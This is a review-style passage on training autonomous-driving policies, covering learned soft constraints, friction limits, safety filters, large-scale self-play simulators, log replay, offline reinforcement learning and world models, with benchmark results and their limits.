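Human drivers cross these intersections without calculating the worst case, so a designer might learn the constraints from them. Most methods for this need a simulator or a known reward. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns constraints from recorded driving alone. Its planner imitates human drivers and uses no reinforcement learning.

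A neural network first turns the scene into a vectorised embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the lanes, the road users and their relations. From this, the planner generates a set of possible trajectories. Each trajectory $\tau$ gets a reward $r(\tau)$ for its resemblance to human driving and a constraint value $c(\tau)$ between 0, for a violation, and 1, for acceptable driving. The probability of selecting a trajectory is

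$$P(\tau)=\frac{c(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_i c(\tau_i)\,e^{r(\tau_i)}}.$$

Without the constraint values, this is a maximum-entropy model. It favours trajectories with high rewards but otherwise spreads the probability as evenly as possible.

Suppose three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model without constraints gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With constraint values of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the probabilities become 18%, 58% and 24%, making the second trajectory the most likely. But the constraint is soft, so a trajectory with a value of 0.05 can still be more likely than one with a value of 1 if its reward is just over 3 points higher, because $e^3$ is about 20.

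To train the constraint network, Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues assign a 0 to trajectories that would lead to a collision or leave the mapped road. The trajectory closest to the human driver's gets a 1, and other acceptable trajectories get no label. If the car has been stationary for too long and a safe way to move exists, trajectories that stay put also get a 0, so waiting at a red light or in a traffic jam does not count as a violation.

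The planner then drove in closed loop, so each decision changed the situation it faced next. On inD, the collision rate fell from 29.6% without constraints to between 22.9% and 24.6% with them, depending on which constraints were used. On TrafficJams, a dataset of congested motorways, it fell from 36.9% to between 27.1% and 32.6%. The success rate rose by 5 to 9 percentage points across the two datasets. On inD, adding the rule against getting stuck raised the success rate from 67.4% to 69.2%, but also raised the collision rate from 23.1% to 24.6%.

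Even with constraints, the planner drove only about 250 m between collisions on inD. Krasowski and colleagues' filter caused no collisions on recordings from the same dataset but rarely reached its goal. The two tests used different scenes and counted collisions differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, neither method could cross inD's intersections both safely and reliably.

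A planner that learns from recordings can generate a trajectory that hits a recorded vehicle, label it as a violation and learn from it without a real crash. But it cannot learn this way from events that were never recorded, such as a child running out from behind a van, and Ma and colleagues' search showed that recordings contain very few hidden dangers. Near misses are also a problem, because a trajectory that passes 20 cm from a cyclist is not labeled a violation. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues did not test rare dangers separately, so the lower average collision rate does not show that the planner handles them better.

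### Driving at the limit of grip

A constraint also has to account for the road surface. If both cars in the earlier RSS example can brake at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road, the required gap is 17 m, hardly more than the 15 m for cars that both brake at 4 m/s². But if the car ahead has winter tyres and can still brake at 4 m/s², the gap doubles to 34 m. Calculating a safe gap therefore requires knowing the grip of both cars.

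Grip limits cornering as well. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis, to $\mu g/u$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $u$ is speed. With $\mu = 1$, the car may turn at up to 28° per second at 20 m/s, but only 14° per second at 40 m/s. The paper also limits the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. It imposes both limits as penalty constraints with Lagrange multipliers.

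In simulated laps of a Berlin street circuit, the policy averaged 53.9 seconds. A version without the two limits took 46.1 seconds but had sideslip violations about twice as often. The limits changed the rate of yaw-rate violations by only about 10%. A simpler learning method that penalised the same violations had far fewer of them but took 104.6 seconds per lap, since the easiest way to stay within a limit that tightens with speed is to drive slowly. Leng and colleagues guided their policy along a precomputed racing line, which gave it a faster way to drive within similar limits.

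The simulator used a linear tyre model, in which the sideways force keeps growing as the tyre slips more. With real tyres, this force reaches a maximum and then the tyres slide. The simulated car could therefore break the sideslip limit without spinning, and the fastest laps may not be possible on a real track. The friction was also constant, so the experiment did not test what happens if the car hits a wet patch.

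A sideslip limit designed to stop the rear tyres from sliding would rule out drifting, because drifting means deliberately sliding them. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, instead limit how far the car may stray from its path. They consider drifting useful for emergencies on slippery roads as well as for racing.

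At each step, their policy outputs a path curvature and a friction coefficient. The predictive filter adjusts the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path and 0.2 radians (about 11°) of the desired heading. A conventional controller then uses both values to calculate the steering and the driving force for a stable drift. The policy learns whichever friction value reduces the tracking error rather than measuring friction, so the value also compensates for other faults in the tyre model.

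A policy that also adjusted the friction coefficient had an 11.5% lower speed error than one that chose only the curvature. Adding the filter then reduced the average distance from the path by 26%. On three new tracks, the typical path error rose from 0.13 m to between 0.26 and 0.39 m, but remained below that of a conventional planner. These tracks differed in their curves but not their surfaces, so the tests do not show that the policy can adapt to a change in grip.

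The filter also did not make early training safe. Although it corrected the policy heavily, path errors still built up until the car was more than 5 m off its path, which ended training runs early. One likely reason is that the filter checked only the curvature, while the friction value went straight to the controller. Its prediction also assumed that speed, sideslip and yaw rate would stay constant, which is least accurate when a drift is going wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where these failures caused no damage.

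### Ways to widen coverage and what they cost

**Horizon.** Looking further ahead lets a filter detect conflicts that LSTC's fixed window of five states would miss, but the predictions quickly become too broad to use. A vehicle that may accelerate at 8 m/s² can be 1 m ahead of its expected position after half a second, 16 m after two seconds and 100 m after five. A filter that keeps the car out of all this space soon leaves it nowhere to go. Krasowski and colleagues limit this problem by checking a short action and attaching a fallback. But the car can then drive only where one of its fallbacks works, and they allowed just two to keep the computing time low.

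**Predictions of other drivers.** A filter can rule out some of these movements by assuming drivers obey traffic law. If Krasowski and colleagues' filter assumed drivers respect give-way signs, it could let the car cross in front of a vehicle that has to yield. But if that driver overlooks the sign, the filter will already have allowed the manoeuvre, and the car could be in a crash even though it might not be at fault.

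*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses different safety conditions for different manoeuvres. The reward depends on a safe distance to the vehicle ahead while the car keeps its lane, and on the distances to all four neighbouring vehicles during a lane change. A table then determines which of four actions the car may take: speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes.

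In CARLA, the policy had no collisions when merging from a slip road in normal traffic, and it completed the merge in 89.8% of test drives. When surrounding cars sometimes forced their way into its lane, 95.4% of merging drives were free of collisions. On a three-lane road, the same kind of disturbance raised the collision rate from zero to 13.4%. The policy received exact positions from the simulator, and every change of context depends on such information. If a real car misidentified another vehicle's lane, it might apply the wrong limit.

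The merging tests also used low speeds for a motorway. The policy's car could drive at most 10 m/s, and the surrounding traffic started at 5 to 6 m/s. Under the stricter braking assumption from the RSS example, a car needs a space of 19 m to merge at 6 m/s, compared with 86 m at 20 m/s. Success at these low speeds is therefore weak evidence that the policy can merge into fast traffic.

**Relaxation rules.** When no action is safe, a filter needs a rule that gives up some protection. Wang's filter first gives up part of the distance to the vehicle behind, whose driver is normally responsible for keeping it. The table that Yan and colleagues use instead forbids the car from slowing down if the vehicle behind is too close. If the vehicle ahead is also too close and the other lane isn't clear, the car may only hold its speed. This protects it from being hit from behind, but the car could hit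 the vehicle ahead and would be at fault under RSS.

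## Training at scale in simple simulators

The filters in the previous section were limited by their designers' assumptions about other drivers. A policy could instead learn how traffic behaves, given enough varied experience. Simplifying the simulator makes it practical to generate this experience. Simulators that render camera images run at tens of frames per second, according to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own simulator represents the world only as positions, speeds and road geometry, and computes 1.3 million steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor (GPU), counting one step for each road user it moves.

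Research on walking robots gave this idea early support. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained legged robots to navigate and found that a simple model of the robot's motion, based on real measurements, worked better than more detailed physics. The detailed simulation ran too slowly for large-scale training, and the policies overfitted to errors in its physics. A walking robot is slow and can stop almost anywhere, so the result is weak evidence about tyres and brakes at 100 km/h. But slow simulation and overfitting to physics errors could also be problems when training policies for cars.

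### Self-play in GIGAFLOW

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied this to traffic in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, up to 150 road users share a map, and one neural network with six million parameters controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each starts in a random place and travels to random destinations. The simulator contains no recorded driving or scripted scenarios. It randomly stretches, skews and mirrors its eight artificial maps, which have 136 km of road in total.

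The policy receives the vehicle's own speed and position in its lane, points along the nearby lanes and road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the size, position, heading and velocity of nearby road users. It receives no images. The input also omits other road users' destinations, so the policy must handle approaching cars that may or may not turn. The simulator adds noise to the vehicle's state and movement and hides some of the surroundings.

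Most of the variety comes from randomising the reward. Every road user gets its own weights for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, staying in its lane, obeying lights and signs, and driving smoothly. The policy receives only the weights of the vehicle it controls. A driver with a low weight on red lights learns to run them, and a few drivers are willing to drive against the traffic, so the others have to learn to drive among vehicles that might do either.

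These weights act as penalties for violating constraints, and their values are randomized during training. A Lagrangian method settles on one value during training, but GIGAFLOW's policy learns to drive under a range of values, and the developer picks one afterwards. Lowering the weight on red lights makes the trained policy more likely to run them, without retraining. No part of the system blocks unsafe actions, whatever the weights.

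Vehicle properties vary too. The same network squeezes a narrow vehicle past an obstacle and makes a three-point turn with a long one. It can do this because the simulator gives it each vehicle's dimensions and handling. On a real car, someone would have to supply those values, and the handling values would be wrong if the road suddenly became icy.

One machine with eight GPUs simulates 7.2 million km of driving per hour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. That is about 300,000 times as much driving as Roach, the CARLA policy described earlier, had in training. The run costs under $8,000, at less than $5 per million km.

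The amount of training seems to matter. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at several points in training on a road where an accident forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, ten times as many as in Roach's entire training, the cars still drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, some merged from the far lane, but not reliably. After 100 billion, or about 90 million km of driving, they all got through every time. Nobody could collect that much experience on a real road, so this approach depends more than most on a simulator, where crashes are harmless.

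### Benchmarks it was not trained for

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo scenes, without training it on any of them, and report that it beat the best specialised planner on each. On nuPlan's Val14 test set it scored 93.8 out of 100, according to the comparison by Wu and colleagues. PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored 92.1.

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and attribute nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In 44,097 Waymo scenes it had 187 collisions, of which they consider five avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the developers' own judgments, and the policy was at fault in some of the nuPlan collisions under the benchmark's rules, which gave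 it 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

The tests are also short and lenient. Val14 scenarios last 15 seconds each and total under five hours of driving, and nuPlan's scoring ignores red-light violations. The other cars follow versions of IDM, so they brake for a car in front of them. Still, a policy that drives well in IDM traffic without having trained in it has learned something more general than how to drive among copies of itself.

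In the study's best-known result, a vehicle went 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents in long simulated drives. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Every simulated vehicle ran the same policy, with its weights set to prioritise safety and with less noise than in training. The result shows that the policy is consistent in traffic made up entirely of its own cautious copies, but it doesn't estimate how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

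### Volume or variety

More self-play does not automatically prepare a policy for other kinds of traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies for 100 billion steps with two fixed rewards, one simple and one more detailed, and tested them during training in both self-play traffic and IDM traffic. Performance differed between the two, and further training did not close the gap. The paper attributes GIGAFLOW's broader competence to its randomised rewards, which create different driving styles within self-play.

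Training on a greater variety of roads also helps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests with IDM traffic. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. Using 50,000 maps did not reduce it further (3.8%), although the rate of all collisions, whoever was at fault, fell from 9.0% to 7.6%. GIGAFLOW worked with only eight maps, but they are large enough for long journeys and it distorts them at random, so the number of maps is only a rough measure of variety.

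A small amount of human driving data partly made up for a shortage of maps. With 100 maps, thirty minutes of human demonstrations cut the at-fault rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Oddly, three hours of demonstrations cut it less, to 21.8%.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a third, smaller-scale project, which used self-play to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy them. The policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections in specially built tests without colliding. But they fell short of GIGAFLOW on the CARLA and Waymo benchmarks. They also exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

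That last fault resembles the one Fu and colleagues found in policies trained among IDM cars. Pushing in usually works when every other driver is a copy of the policy being trained and is also trained to avoid crashes, but a driver who isn't paying attention does not make room.

### TerraZero's manufactured hazards

Wu and colleagues, most of them at the simulation company Applied Intuition, try to add the variety they think GIGAFLOW lacks. They object that its maps are artificial, it has no construction zones or jaywalkers, and it uses the same equations of motion for every kind of road user.

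TerraZero takes real road layouts from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets, along with five CARLA towns, and discards the recorded driving. It fills the roads with learning vehicles and road users that follow fixed rules. The rule-based road users include parked lorries, groups of crashed cars, lane closures with cones and workers, and pedestrians who cross the road away from crossings. They keep the policy from learning behaviour that works only around copies of itself. Traffic signals change at random intervals, and vehicle sizes, handling and reward weights vary between episodes.

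Wu and colleagues' simulator reaches 2.8 million steps per second on eight GPUs. They list GIGAFLOW at 530,000, about a fifth of that, but GIGAFLOW's reported 4.4 billion steps per hour is 1.2 million per second. The advantage may therefore be closer to a factor of two, depending on what counts as a step.

The trained driving policy scored 94.2 on Val14, slightly above GIGAFLOW. It also had the best result on InterPlan, a benchmark that rewrites nuPlan scenes to include hazards such as accident sites and jaywalkers. TerraZero trains on nuPlan's road layouts and includes similar hazards, so these tests are closer to its training than they were to GIGAFLOW's. Wu and colleagues did not retrain the policy for each benchmark, but they did choose its reward and handling settings separately for each one. A car on a real road would need settings that work in situations not known in advance.

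The policy's observations limit where it can drive. They include at most 20 other road users, all within 50 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs more than 50 m to stop from any speed above about 88 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. On a motorway, the policy could therefore detect a stationary vehicle too late to stop, regardless of how long it had trained. Training with a longer range would fix this but would be slower. Wu and colleagues also leave the simulator's observation noise off by default, so the policy normally trains on exact positions.

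### Practising inside recorded scenes

Log replay is an even simpler source of traffic, but the replayed vehicles do not react to the policy's car. The scores of a recorded human drive on Val14 show how large this problem is. The table gives them first with the other vehicles replayed and then with most of those vehicles following IDM.

| Driver | How the policy learned | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
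|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | – | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Flow Planner | Imitation of recordings | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| DriveMLP | Reinforcement learning in log replay | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning in replay and IDM traffic | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | – | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Self-play and rule-based traffic | – | 94.2 |

Replaying the recorded human path scores 13 points lower when the surrounding traffic changes, because the driver was responding to cars that are no longer in the same places. In a similar run by Wu and colleagues, replaying the human drive caused a collision in about 14% of scenarios, and a policy that reproduced the recording perfectly would cause the same collisions.

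*DriveMLP*, from Mercedes-Benz and its university partners, nevertheless uses the recorded path as its only guide. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the car and the recorded human position, $\kappa$ the distance the human covered in that step, and $v$ and $v^*$ the two speeds. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$r=w\,e^{-a\delta/\kappa}+(1-w)\,e^{-b|v-v^*|}.$$

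Dividing by $\kappa$ allows more deviation at higher speeds. With $a=1$, a car that is half a metre off earns 61% of the position reward if the human moved 1 m in that step, and 78% if the human moved 2 m.

The drive ends with a fixed penalty if the car hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded path. The last rule is necessary because the replayed traffic no longer makes sense once the car is somewhere the human never was. As a result, training covers recovery from small errors but not the outcome of picking another lane or waiting for a later gap. The policy's remaining failures include late braking, overshooting turns and missing gaps in traffic.

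Within those limits, training in log replay is very effective. The same network scored 32.4 in IDM traffic when it only imitated the recordings, and 86.5 after training in log replay. The network trained in log replay also lost fewer points than Flow Planner when the traffic began to react. The developers suspect that a policy trained only by imitation learns to infer the right action from other cars' movements, which fails once those cars respond to it. Correcting its own errors may make a policy rely more on its own speed and steering.

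*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, describes a larger system. Its driving policy, DriveRL, trained in simulations that start from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes, half with replayed traffic and half with IDM vehicles. Training ran 196,608 scenes at once on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours, which amounts to about 330 years of driving if each update used one full 22-second rollout.

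The Xiaomi team found another problem with log replay. Some vehicles appear only partway through a recording. If the policy's car has left the human's path, a vehicle can appear right in front of it or on top of it, and the policy is penalised for a crash that no driver could have avoided. The simulator therefore adds a late vehicle only if the car is within 5 m and about 20° of the recorded position and heading, and only if the added vehicle would not hit anyone. This prevents unavoidable crashes, but it also removes some traffic just when the car is driving differently from the human.

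The reward is also built to make trade-offs harder. Collisions and other serious failures bring a penalty and end the drive. In every other step, the policy earns

$$\frac{1}{110}\,q_1q_2q_3q_4q_5q_6,$$

where each $q$ is a score between 0 and 1 for some aspect of safety, rule-following or comfort, and 110 is the number of steps in a drive. There is a separate bonus for reaching the goal. If all six scores are 0.9, their product is 0.53. If one of them drops to zero, the reward for that step is zero, however good the others are. With a weighted sum, smooth driving could have compensated for a dangerously small gap. Even so, this is still only a penalty constraint.

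DriveRL can also check its choice while driving. It samples up to 63 alternative actions, simulates a few steps after each, and switches only if one has a clearly higher estimated return. This raised its average score over six nuPlan tests from 93.0 to 93.6. The check resembles a predictive filter, but it does not guarantee safety because it compares estimated rewards and has no verified fallback.

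### From exact positions to cameras

All of these policies need to be given the positions of other road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left perception out. GIGAFLOW's policy handled some real errors in the nuPlan and Waymo scenes, such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. But automatic labelling tools had already turned the sensor data into objects, and the benchmarks don't update the camera's view when the car does something unexpected.

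DriveZero connects its policy, DriveRL, to cameras without rendering images. Each moment in a recording has camera images and the positions of surrounding objects. DriveRL generates a trajectory from the positions, and a second network learns to produce the same trajectory from the images. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short trajectories planned from real images, this camera-only planner scored 94.8, the same as the human driver.

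Part of that result supports the case for variety. Copying DriveRL's trajectories worked slightly worse than copying the human ones (93.6 against 93.9 with a smaller network). The score rose to 94.4 when the Xiaomi team gave DriveRL different destinations in the same scene, so that the planner could learn from several trajectories for each set of pictures instead of the single one in a human recording.

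The planner did much worse when its decisions changed what the cameras showed next. On HUGSIM, a simulator reconstructed from real street scenes, it completed 53.9% of the route on average. With extra training scenes from another simulator, it completed 54.5% overall, but only 34.6% on the hard routes. The team did not test DriveRL there with exact positions, so some of the shortfall may come from harder traffic rather than perception. But these figures better indicate how a camera-driven car would perform than scores above 90 with perfect information.

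*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains a policy through self-play in Gigapixel, a simulator that renders simple images quickly enough for this purpose. The trained policy then needs only light adaptation to real images. It completed 50.1% of the HUGSIM routes in the Xiaomi team's comparison. Simple images may therefore be enough for learning to drive, although neither system is close to reliable in that test.

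### A self-play policy on a real road

The Xiaomi team put DriveRL into real cars. They trained this version with self-play, which had made little difference on nuPlan. They attribute that to the benchmark, where interacting naturally with the IDM cars brings no benefit, and they expect real drivers to behave more like the self-play traffic. They also trained on the company's own recordings, varied the simulation widely and mixed in flawed output from the cars' perception system. *DriveZero* reports that the policy controlled a vehicle from a small fleet on a crowded urban road, while onboard systems detected objects and mapped the road.

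This deployment shows that a driving policy trained partly by self-play in a simple simulator can control a real car in dense traffic, at least for the length of a demonstration. But the team's account gives no distance driven, number of takeovers or collision rate, and no comparison with a policy trained in a more realistic simulator. It is therefore unclear whether the simulator's simplicity helped, as it did for the walking robots, or how much the car depended on a person ready to intervene.

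Other researchers are more cautious. For planners that take object positions as input, *DriveMLP* describes transfer to real cars as "yet to be fully realized". *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles for self-play policies, since a car that drives well by its own conventions may still be unpredictable to the people around it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody should make claims about self-play policies in the physical world before addressing the transfer from simulation.

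This approach still needs a simulator, though not a realistic one. GIGAFLOW needs one for all of its 1.6 billion km of driving, and even DriveMLP, which only replays recordings, needs a model of how its own car moves. Building a simple simulator is far easier than reproducing city streets in photographic detail, so a developer without a high-fidelity simulator could realistically train this way. The resulting policy will have made most of its early mistakes in simulation, but its safety on a road will still depend on the perception system and on whatever checks its actions there.

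## Training on recorded drives and in learned simulators

Even a simple simulator needs someone to write rules for its vehicles and traffic. Car fleets already record large amounts of real traffic, and a policy can learn from these recordings without a hand-built simulator. It can train on them directly, through offline reinforcement learning, or practise in a neural network simulator trained on them. The shortage of crashes in recorded driving is a problem for both methods.

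### Why untried actions look too good

Most offline methods train a neural network, the critic, to estimate a value $Q(s,a)$. This is the total future reward the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The critic learns by making its estimates consistent from one step to the next:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next recorded state, and $a'$ is the action the current policy would choose in $s'$. If no recorded driver took an action like $a'$ in a state like $s'$, the critic has to extrapolate the value of $a'$.

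Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry before a blind bend. Every recorded driver stayed behind the lorry, and doing so is worth 10 points. Overtaking is worth −20 on average, but no recording shows it, and the critic's estimate happens to be 15. The policy therefore learns to overtake. In online training it would soon crash, and the critic would lower its estimate. Offline, nothing corrects the estimate, and the formula carries the error back to earlier states, whose values are then overestimated too. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the policy picks the actions with the highest estimates, many of which are too high.

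*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counters this by adding a term to the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\big).$$

Minimising this term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the rest of the loss keeps the values of recorded actions close to what the data support, so the term mostly lowers the values of actions missing from the data. The value of overtaking might fall from 15 to below 10, and the policy would then stay behind the lorry. With a suitable $\alpha$, the critic doesn't overestimate the policy's average value, though it can still overestimate the values of some actions.

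The method rejects overtaking because nobody recorded it, and it would mark down a life-saving emergency swerve for the same reason.

In driving, how well conservative Q-learning performs depends on what it is compared with. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained one policy with conservative Q-learning and others by imitation, all on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. On 1,000 unseen scenarios, the conservative Q-learning policy succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best imitation policy and had a collision rate 7.4 times lower. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, a conservative Q-learning policy that learned from a cautious motorway controller did not outperform it. Much like the controller, the policy avoided collisions by trailing slower vehicles.

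### What a cost limit adds

Safe offline reinforcement learning adds a limit on cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the usual form, which is a CMDP with an extra condition:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\kappa,\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon.$$

$V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The last condition keeps the policy close to $\pi_\beta$, the behaviour in the recordings, because the estimates of both totals become unreliable further away.

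This formulation assumes that the dataset contains both safe and unsafe driving. If every recorded step has a cost of zero, a critic that predicts zero for every action fits the data perfectly, and every policy appears to meet the limit. The closeness condition is then the only protection against unsafe actions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by assuming the learner also has a written description of the safety constraint.

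Developers can also label planned paths that would hit a recorded vehicle, as Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues did, but this assumes that the other driver would have moved the same way whatever the autonomous car did.

### A constraint on interactions

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) addresses this last problem. Suppose a car waits at a junction while another approaches without slowing. Recorded drivers often pull out at junctions, but mostly when the approaching car is far away or slows down. A condition that covers only the policy's own path leaves out this difference, so pulling out looks well supported by the data.

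Their method therefore measures how well a new path fits the recorded movements of the other road users. Let $\tau$ be the car's recorded path, $\hat\tau$ the path the policy proposes, and $\tau_a$ the recorded movements of the others. The loss of fit is

$$\Delta_I=\log\frac{p(\tau_a\mid s,\tau)}{p(\tau_a\mid s,\hat\tau)}.$$

If an approaching driver keeps a steady speed in 40% of cases when the car waits and in 2% when it pulls out, $\Delta_I$ is $\log 20$, or about 3. The policy incurs a penalty for any $\Delta_I$ above a tolerance, so this is a penalty constraint.

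Because these probabilities would be very hard to estimate directly, Selim and colleagues train two classifiers to tell recorded paths from the policy's own. One takes only the car's path as input, and the other also takes the surrounding traffic. Subtracting their scores leaves the part that depends on the interaction. The method also averages the estimates of five critics and subtracts their standard deviation, which discourages the policy from choosing paths on which the critics disagree.

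The training data was about 741,000 short driving segments from nuPlan, each with a path for the next 3.2 seconds. The table compares imitation, offline reinforcement learning without the interaction constraint, and the full method on three nuPlan test sets. Each cell gives the score in replayed traffic, then in traffic that reacts to the car.

| Method | Val14 | Test14-Hard | Test14-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
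| Imitation | 89.8 / 82.4 | 78.4 / 68.2 | 92.0 / 82.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 89.4 / 83.4 | 78.8 / 70.1 | 90.7 / 83.0 |
| With interaction constraint | 91.3 / 84.3 | 78.3 / 72.9 | 93.3 / 86.3 |

As expected, the constraint helped most in reactive traffic. Without it, offline reinforcement learning was hardly better than imitation. The scores are averages over ten checkpoints saved 2,000 training steps apart, with spreads of about 0.5 to 2 points. The gains on Val14 are therefore uncertain, and the spreads are a poor guide to how a new training run would perform.

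On InterPlan, the benchmark of rewritten nuPlan scenes, the method scored 51.1 in scenes with jaywalkers, against 43.6 for Flow Planner, an imitation-based planner. But when it had to edge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8, against Flow Planner's 73.0. Selim and colleagues also ran the policy on a full-size lorry on a snow-covered test track, where it followed and overtook other vehicles, but they report only qualitative results from these trials.

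DriveRL, TerraZero and GIGAFLOW, whose policies were trained in simple simulators, all scored about 94 on Val14 in reactive traffic, compared with 84.3 for the policy trained offline. Their networks and training data also differ, so simulator training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that offline training loses a lot of performance because the policy never trains on the results of its own driving.

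### Practising inside a world model

World-model training restores that feedback without a hand-built simulator. Developers first train a neural network, the world model, on recorded drives to predict the next state or camera image from the current one and the car's action. The policy then starts from a recorded moment and chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats for a number of steps. The training algorithm scores the resulting sequence, called a rollout, and updates the policy.

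A policy trained in a learned model can learn to exploit the model's errors. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) gives an example from a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The policy discovered a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters in the learned model from ever firing. In one version of the model, policies reached the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time, then did worse than random play in the real game. Optimisation finds such errors because training rewards any behaviour that raises the score in the model, even if it would fail in the real environment. In driving, a policy might learn to accelerate towards a gap if the model tends to make other cars disappear from it.

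One remedy is to subtract the model's uncertainty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Developers often estimate the uncertainty $u$ by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. With $\lambda=2$, a familiar manoeuvre with a reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 has a penalised reward of 4.6, while an unfamiliar one with a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 3 has a penalised reward of only 2. *MOPO* (2020) proves that a policy trained this way can do as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is low, provided that $u$ bounds the model's error.

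That condition is hard to meet for crashes. If none of the recordings contains a collision, all the models may wrongly predict that the other car will brake. Their predictions would agree, so the penalty would be small.

Short rollouts also limit the damage because model errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate. If a model overstates the gap to the car ahead by 10 cm more at each step, the error is half a metre after five steps and five metres after 50. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) trains a driving policy on a mix of short generated rollouts and newly collected driving. Performance first rose and then fell as the rollouts became longer. But a short rollout often ends before the consequences of an action appear, so the critic has to estimate the value of everything that happens later, and its estimates may again be too high.

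### comma.ai's steering policy

The company comma.ai used a world model to train a policy that has since driven on real roads. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) say they believe it is the first real-world driving policy to have learned from its own driving in such a model. They trained their main world model on 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours of driving. It generates five camera images per second from the last two seconds of video and the car's next position.

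The model also receives one second of footage from later in the same recording, and the drive it generates has to end where that footage was taken. If the policy has drifted to the edge of its lane, the same network plans a path back to where the human driver was going, and the policy learns to copy that plan. Strictly speaking, this is imitation, since there is no reward, but the policy learns in situations its own mistakes created.

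Goff and colleagues compared this with an older kind of simulator, which uses estimated distances to shift each recorded image to a new viewpoint. The shifted images contain distortions that grow with the size of the shift, and the policy learned to use them to estimate how far off course it was. That cue would be useless on a real road, so the researchers added noise that limits the image network's output to about 700 bits, too little to pass on every small distortion.

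The steering tests still relied on a hand-built simulator, MetaDrive. A policy trained only on recordings passed 5 of 24 lane-keeping tests and 8 of 20 lane-change tests. The policy trained in the world model passed all 24 lane-keeping tests and 19 of the lane-change tests, and the one trained on shifted images passed every test. Yet the policy trained only on recordings had predicted human paths most accurately, so that kind of accuracy is a poor measure of a policy's ability to correct itself.

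Both simulator-trained policies then ran in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, in the cars of 500 users for about two months. The world-model policy made 40,026 trips and was switched on for 52.5% of the distance, compared with 48.1% for the other policy. This is evidence that a policy can learn usable steering in a learned simulator, but drivers were expected to step in and the study gives engagement figures rather than collision rates, so it doesn't show that either policy could drive safely without supervision. Conventional cruise control managed the car's speed, so the learned policy did not decide when to brake.

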